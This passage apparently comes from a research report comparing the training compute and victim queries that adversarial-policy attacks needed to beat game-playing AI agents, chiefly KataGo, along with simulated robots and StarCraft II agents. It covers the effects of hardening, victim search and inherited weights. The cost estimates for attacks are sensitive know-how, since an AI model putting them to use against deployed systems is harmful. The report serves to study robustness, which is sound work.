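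| Attack of Bui and colleagues, same robots | Below human | 680–1,360M steps | 35M steps | 2.6–5.1% | 67% in You Shall Not Pass | Moves, game state and rewards | 35M |
| Attack of Guo and colleagues, StarCraft II on a small map | Beats the built-in opponents | | 1.05M iterations | | 98%, average of six runs | Moves and rewards | about 1M |
| Neutral units, StarCraft II battle | Beats the built-in AI | | 2M battles | | Victims fail to win 92% of battles | Results of battles | |
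| AlphaStar's main exploiters | Above 99.8% of ladder players when finished | 1,408 TPU-days | up to 30–59 TPU-days (imitation training not included) | up to 2.1–4.2% | Target above 70%, against victims still in training | Moves and observations | up to 2–4 billion |
| Passing attack, Latest | Weak professional | 21,681 | 20.4 | 0.09% | 99.9%, no search | Network | 8.5M |
| Cyclic attack, Latest | Superhuman | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10.3% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10M | Network | 140M |
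| Cyclic attacker, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Superhuman | | 2,223 (2,223) | | 6.1% and 3.5% | Moves | 0 |
| Attack of Timbers and colleagues, AlphaZero replica | Top 300 to slightly superhuman | | | | 90% without search, 65% at 800 visits | Network | |
| Renewed cyclic attack, KataGo of May 2023 | Superhuman | 25,888 | 3,378 (2,223) | 13.0% | 47% at 4,096 visits | Network | 42M |
| Narrow rings, KataGo of December 2023 | Superhuman | 33,482 | 4,476 (3,378) | 13.4% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | Network | 160M |
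| Gift, KataGo of December 2023 | Superhuman | 33,482 | 1,861 (164) | 5.6% | 91% at 512 visits | Network | 160M |
| Big rings, KataGo of May 2024 | Superhuman | 41,511 | 3,671 (3,378) | 8.8% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | Network | 53M |
| Last attacker of the nine rounds | Superhuman | 28,296 | 7,337 (6,332) | 25.9% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | Network | 160M |
| Bamboo joints, nine-round victim | Superhuman | 28,296 | 1,401 (164) | 5.0% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | Network | 140M |
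| Opening passes, nine-round victim | Superhuman | 28,296 | 2,434 (2,223) | 8.6% | 91% at 512 visits, 5% at 4,096 | Network | 24M |
| Cyclic attack, transformer | About the best humans | 563 | 2,632 (2,223) | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits | Network | 82M |
| For comparison: Latest playing ordinary Go, nine-round victim | Superhuman | 28,296 | 21,681 | 77% | 66%, both sides at 4,096 visits | None | 0 |

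Excluding the comparison row, twelve of the fourteen ratios are below 15 percent. The results are far from independent, though, because the three robot attacks share the same victims and eight of the Go attackers were developed from the training run that produced the cyclic attack. Adam Gleave is also an author of all three papers behind the original robot attack and the attacks on KataGo.

The last attacker of the nine rounds scores 59 percent against the nine-round victim, lower than the 66 percent that Latest, in the comparison row, scores by playing ordinary Go. But Latest took three times as much training compute as the attacker, and it searches 4,096 positions per move to the attacker's 600.

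### One attack, four denominators

The next table divides the compute of the passing and cyclic attacks by four different figures for KataGo. The cyclic attacker had used 1,206 GPU-days of training compute when it won 94 percent of games against Latest with 4,096 visits.

| KataGo compute, GPU-days | Passing attack, 20.4 | Cyclic attack, 1,206 | Cyclic attack, 2,223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 513: when it first beat ELF OpenGo | 4.0% | 235% | 433% |
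| 6,730: the third major run alone | 0.30% | 17.9% | 33.0% |
| 15,881: lower bound for Latest | 0.13% | 7.6% | 14.0% |
| 21,681: higher estimate for Latest | 0.09% | 5.6% | 10.3% |

Only the volunteers' share of Latest's total compute is uncertain. If the volunteers had contributed nothing, the full cyclic attack would have used 33 percent of Latest's compute, so an error in estimating their share cannot raise the ratio above 33 percent.

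The 513 GPU-days figure is for a much weaker network than Latest, and the cyclic attacker did not train to beat that network. But 513 GPU-days was enough to train a program that beats ELF OpenGo, and the full cyclic attack used enough compute to do that four times.

A program comparable to the best network of 2019 would have had almost no chance against Latest. Wang and colleagues estimate that such a network, with 1,600 visits, is 823 Elo points stronger than Latest without search. Latest with 512 visits is 1,762 points stronger than the same baseline. With a gap of about 940 points, the older program would win roughly one game in 220, even with three times as much search. KataGo's developers and volunteers used some 20,000 more GPU-days of ordinary training to close that gap, whereas the cyclic attacker learned to beat Latest without closing it, using 1,206 GPU-days.

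The 467 percent for the transformer is based on estimates for efficient runs. With the GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues actually used, the ratio is 235 percent. If the compute for the inherited weights is left out, the same change lowers the ratio from 73 to 57 percent. The attacker also beat their small convolutional network, which took 121 GPU-days to train. One could put this ratio at 2,200 percent, counting all of the attacker's training compute, or at zero, because none of that training was against this network.

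The apparent gap between 2 percent for robots and 10 to 14 percent for Go also depends on the unit, because the robot ratios count training steps. The cyclic attacker took 4.6 percent as many training steps as Latest, much closer to the 1.5 to 2.9 percent of the original robot attack. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which victims were easier to exploit.

### Victim search and hardening

The victims, methods and stopping points all differ between rows of the large table, so comparing rows cannot show why some victims take more compute to beat than others. A few pairs of results come closer to a controlled experiment.

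The best evidence on how the victim's search affects the compute needed for an attack is the cyclic attacker's training run, since the victim and the method stayed the same. The attacker first beat Latest, playing without search, after 164 GPU-days, or 0.8 percent of Latest's compute. When Latest used 4,096 visits, the attacker needed 750 GPU-days to reach a 65 percent win rate and 1,206 to reach 94 percent. The attack thus took only five to seven times as much compute when the victim searched four thousand times as much. This is a single run, however, and Tseng and colleagues do not give the exact win rate at 164 GPU-days.

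Deeper search by the victim raised the attacker's training compute much more when the victim had already trained against ring attacks. For the bamboo-joint attacker, going from 256 to 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, which Tseng and colleagues attribute mostly to the greater compute needed for training games. The original attacker had found a trap that also worked against deeper search, so it didn't need this extra compute at every level.

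The passing attack needed 20.4 GPU-days of training to beat Latest without search, about an eighth of the 164 that the cyclic attacker needed. The cyclic attacker trained against victims that followed a rule against early passing, but it also started with much weaker opponents, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

The robot experiments are the cleanest test of hardening because Gleave and colleagues attacked the retrained runners with the same algorithm and the same 20 million steps as before. The new attackers did no worse, so attacking the retrained runners took no more than the original training budget.

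The closest comparison in Go is between two attackers that continued from the same 164-GPU-day checkpoint and were given similar training. The bamboo-joint attacker won 4 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, while the original cyclic attacker won 94 percent.

Tseng and colleagues played 54 percent of the training games on the full-size board, compared with 35 percent for Wang and colleagues. Tseng and colleagues also made the attacker win 90 percent of its games, instead of 75, before it moved on from a victim with deep search, and they set the victim to play more as it would in the final tests. They made these changes to help the attacker, so the changes are unlikely to explain why it did worse. Most of the difference probably comes from the nine rounds of defence.

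KataGo's own defence doesn't provide such a pair, because the attacks on its successive networks differed in network design, sequence of opponents and reason for stopping.

### Inherited weights and older opponents

Tseng and colleagues attacked the nine-round victim from two different starting points, which gives a fairly direct test of a warm start.

| Attacker | Started from | New training, GPU-days | Total, GPU-days | Win rate at 512 visits |
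|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo joints | Early cyclic attacker | 1,237 | 1,401 | 81% |
| Opening passes | Fully trained cyclic attacker | 211 | 2,434 | 91% |

The better starting point cut the new training to a sixth but increased the total by 74 percent. The two runs also differed slightly in their first opponents and in when they moved to harder ones, but these differences look too small to matter much.

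Inherited weights are sometimes useful without further training. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds won 66 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. The narrow-ring attacker, which was trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5 percent of games against the nine-round victim.

The value of training against older versions of the victim is harder to judge, because no published experiment trains the same attacker with and without them. The attack on the AlphaZero replica succeeded using only one version of the victim, but without knowing how much compute it used, one can't tell whether it needed more because it had no easier opponents.

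Once an attacker wins some games, small increases in the victim's search can serve the same purpose as older versions of the victim. When Tseng and colleagues doubled the victim's search from 4 to 8 visits while training the gift attacker, the attacker's win rate fell sharply and it made little progress. They then raised the search one visit at a time, which worked.

Tseng and colleagues also considered whether training against many older networks helps an attacker cope with deep search. The narrow-ring attacker had trained against a long series of KataGo networks, and the attacker from the last of the nine rounds came from a line trained against partly hardened victims. Both won games at 65,536 visits, but the big-ring attacker did better than either, though its new training was against only the May 2024 network.

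### Games, moves and network evaluations

The number of victim queries depends on whether one counts games, moves or evaluations of the victim's network. Wang and colleagues report games for their two attacks. For the other Go attacks, one can estimate moves from training steps. Tseng and colleagues state that a million training steps use about 250,000 recorded positions. Each position comes from one move by the attacker, and the victim makes about as many moves as the attacker.

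Dividing the training steps by four gives 136 million victim moves for the cyclic attack, close to the 135 million estimated from its games, so the method seems sound.

The passing attack made about 300 predictions per move, which required some 2.6 billion evaluations of the victim's network in 20.4 GPU-days, or about 1,450 per second. The first 164 GPU-days of the cyclic attack, also against opponents without search, work out at about 1,200 per second. If the whole cyclic run went at a similar speed, its 2,223 GPU-days covered 230 to 280 billion evaluations, of which about 41 billion were the attacker's predictions and the rest were the victim's own search. The total is rough because the early opponents had smaller networks and a search of 131,072 positions may run at a different speed.

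| Attack | Games | Victim's moves | Evaluations of the victim's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot attack, one run | | 20 million | 20 million |
| Neutral units, StarCraft II battle | 2 million | | |
| AlphaStar's main exploiter, longest run | | 2–4 billion | 2–4 billion |
| Passing attack | 91,800 | 8.5 million | 2.6 billion |
| Cyclic attack | 1.01 million | 140 million | 230–280 billion |
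| Pelrine against the KGS bot, even games | 15 | about 1,700 | |

The neutral units played the most games, AlphaStar's exploiters drew the most moves from their victims, and the cyclic attack used the most evaluations. Games differ in length, so 2 million short battles could involve fewer moves than a million games of Go. When either side searches, a single move can take many evaluations. The passing attacker drew fewer than half as many moves from its victim as the robot attacker, which does not search, but used about 130 times as many evaluations.

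Evaluating Latest once also takes far more compute than evaluating one of the robots' small networks. The robot attack therefore used much less compute than the passing attack, even though it involved more moves.

The choice of unit matters most to someone who can reach the victim only through an online service. If the service answered one request per second, the passing attacker's 8.5 million moves would take 98 days, and the cyclic attacker's 140 million would take more than four years. If the attacker also had to query the service for every prediction in its search, the passing attack would take about 80 years.

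Compute ratios can also differ far more than query counts. The attacker that opens by passing has a ratio of 8.6 percent, nearly a hundred times that of the passing attack, but it needed only about three times as many new moves from its victim. Most of its compute went into training the weights it inherited.

### Attacks that failed

Every paper in the large table except the AlphaStar study reports at least one successful attack. Researchers whose attacks all failed have less to publish, and nobody knows how many such researchers there are. The table therefore probably understates the compute and victim queries needed to attack a newly chosen victim.

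Tseng and colleagues trained six attackers against KataGo's hardened networks and the final nine-round victim. Three of them won at least 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and the other three did well only against shallow search. The successful three averaged about 800 GPU-days of new training, but the total for all six comes to about 1,850 GPU-days per success. Someone who needs to beat deep search and expects to fail as often as Tseng and colleagues did should plan to use more than twice the compute of a successful run.

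A similar selection happens within single runs. The narrow-ring attacker's 1,098 GPU-days cover training only up to the version the researchers chose for their tests. The run continued against newer KataGo networks until January 2024, but the ratio excludes that compute. The bamboo-joint attacker also trained past its chosen version and stopped improving. Counting only up to the chosen version is a reasonable way to measure the compute the attack needed, but the researchers could choose that version only after seeing the later results.

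The search level at which a paper reports the win rate also matters. The ratios for the bamboo-joint attack and the attack that opens by passing correspond to win rates at 512 visits, and both attacks nearly always fail at 4,096. To win half the games at 4,096 visits, an outsider using this method would therefore need more than 5.0 percent of the victim's compute from one starting point and more than 8.6 percent from the other.

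Other choices push the published ratios up. Wang and colleagues picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Few of the researchers tried to find the smallest amount of compute needed, and the main compute figure for the cyclic attack includes the long stretch of training after the attack was already winning 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits.
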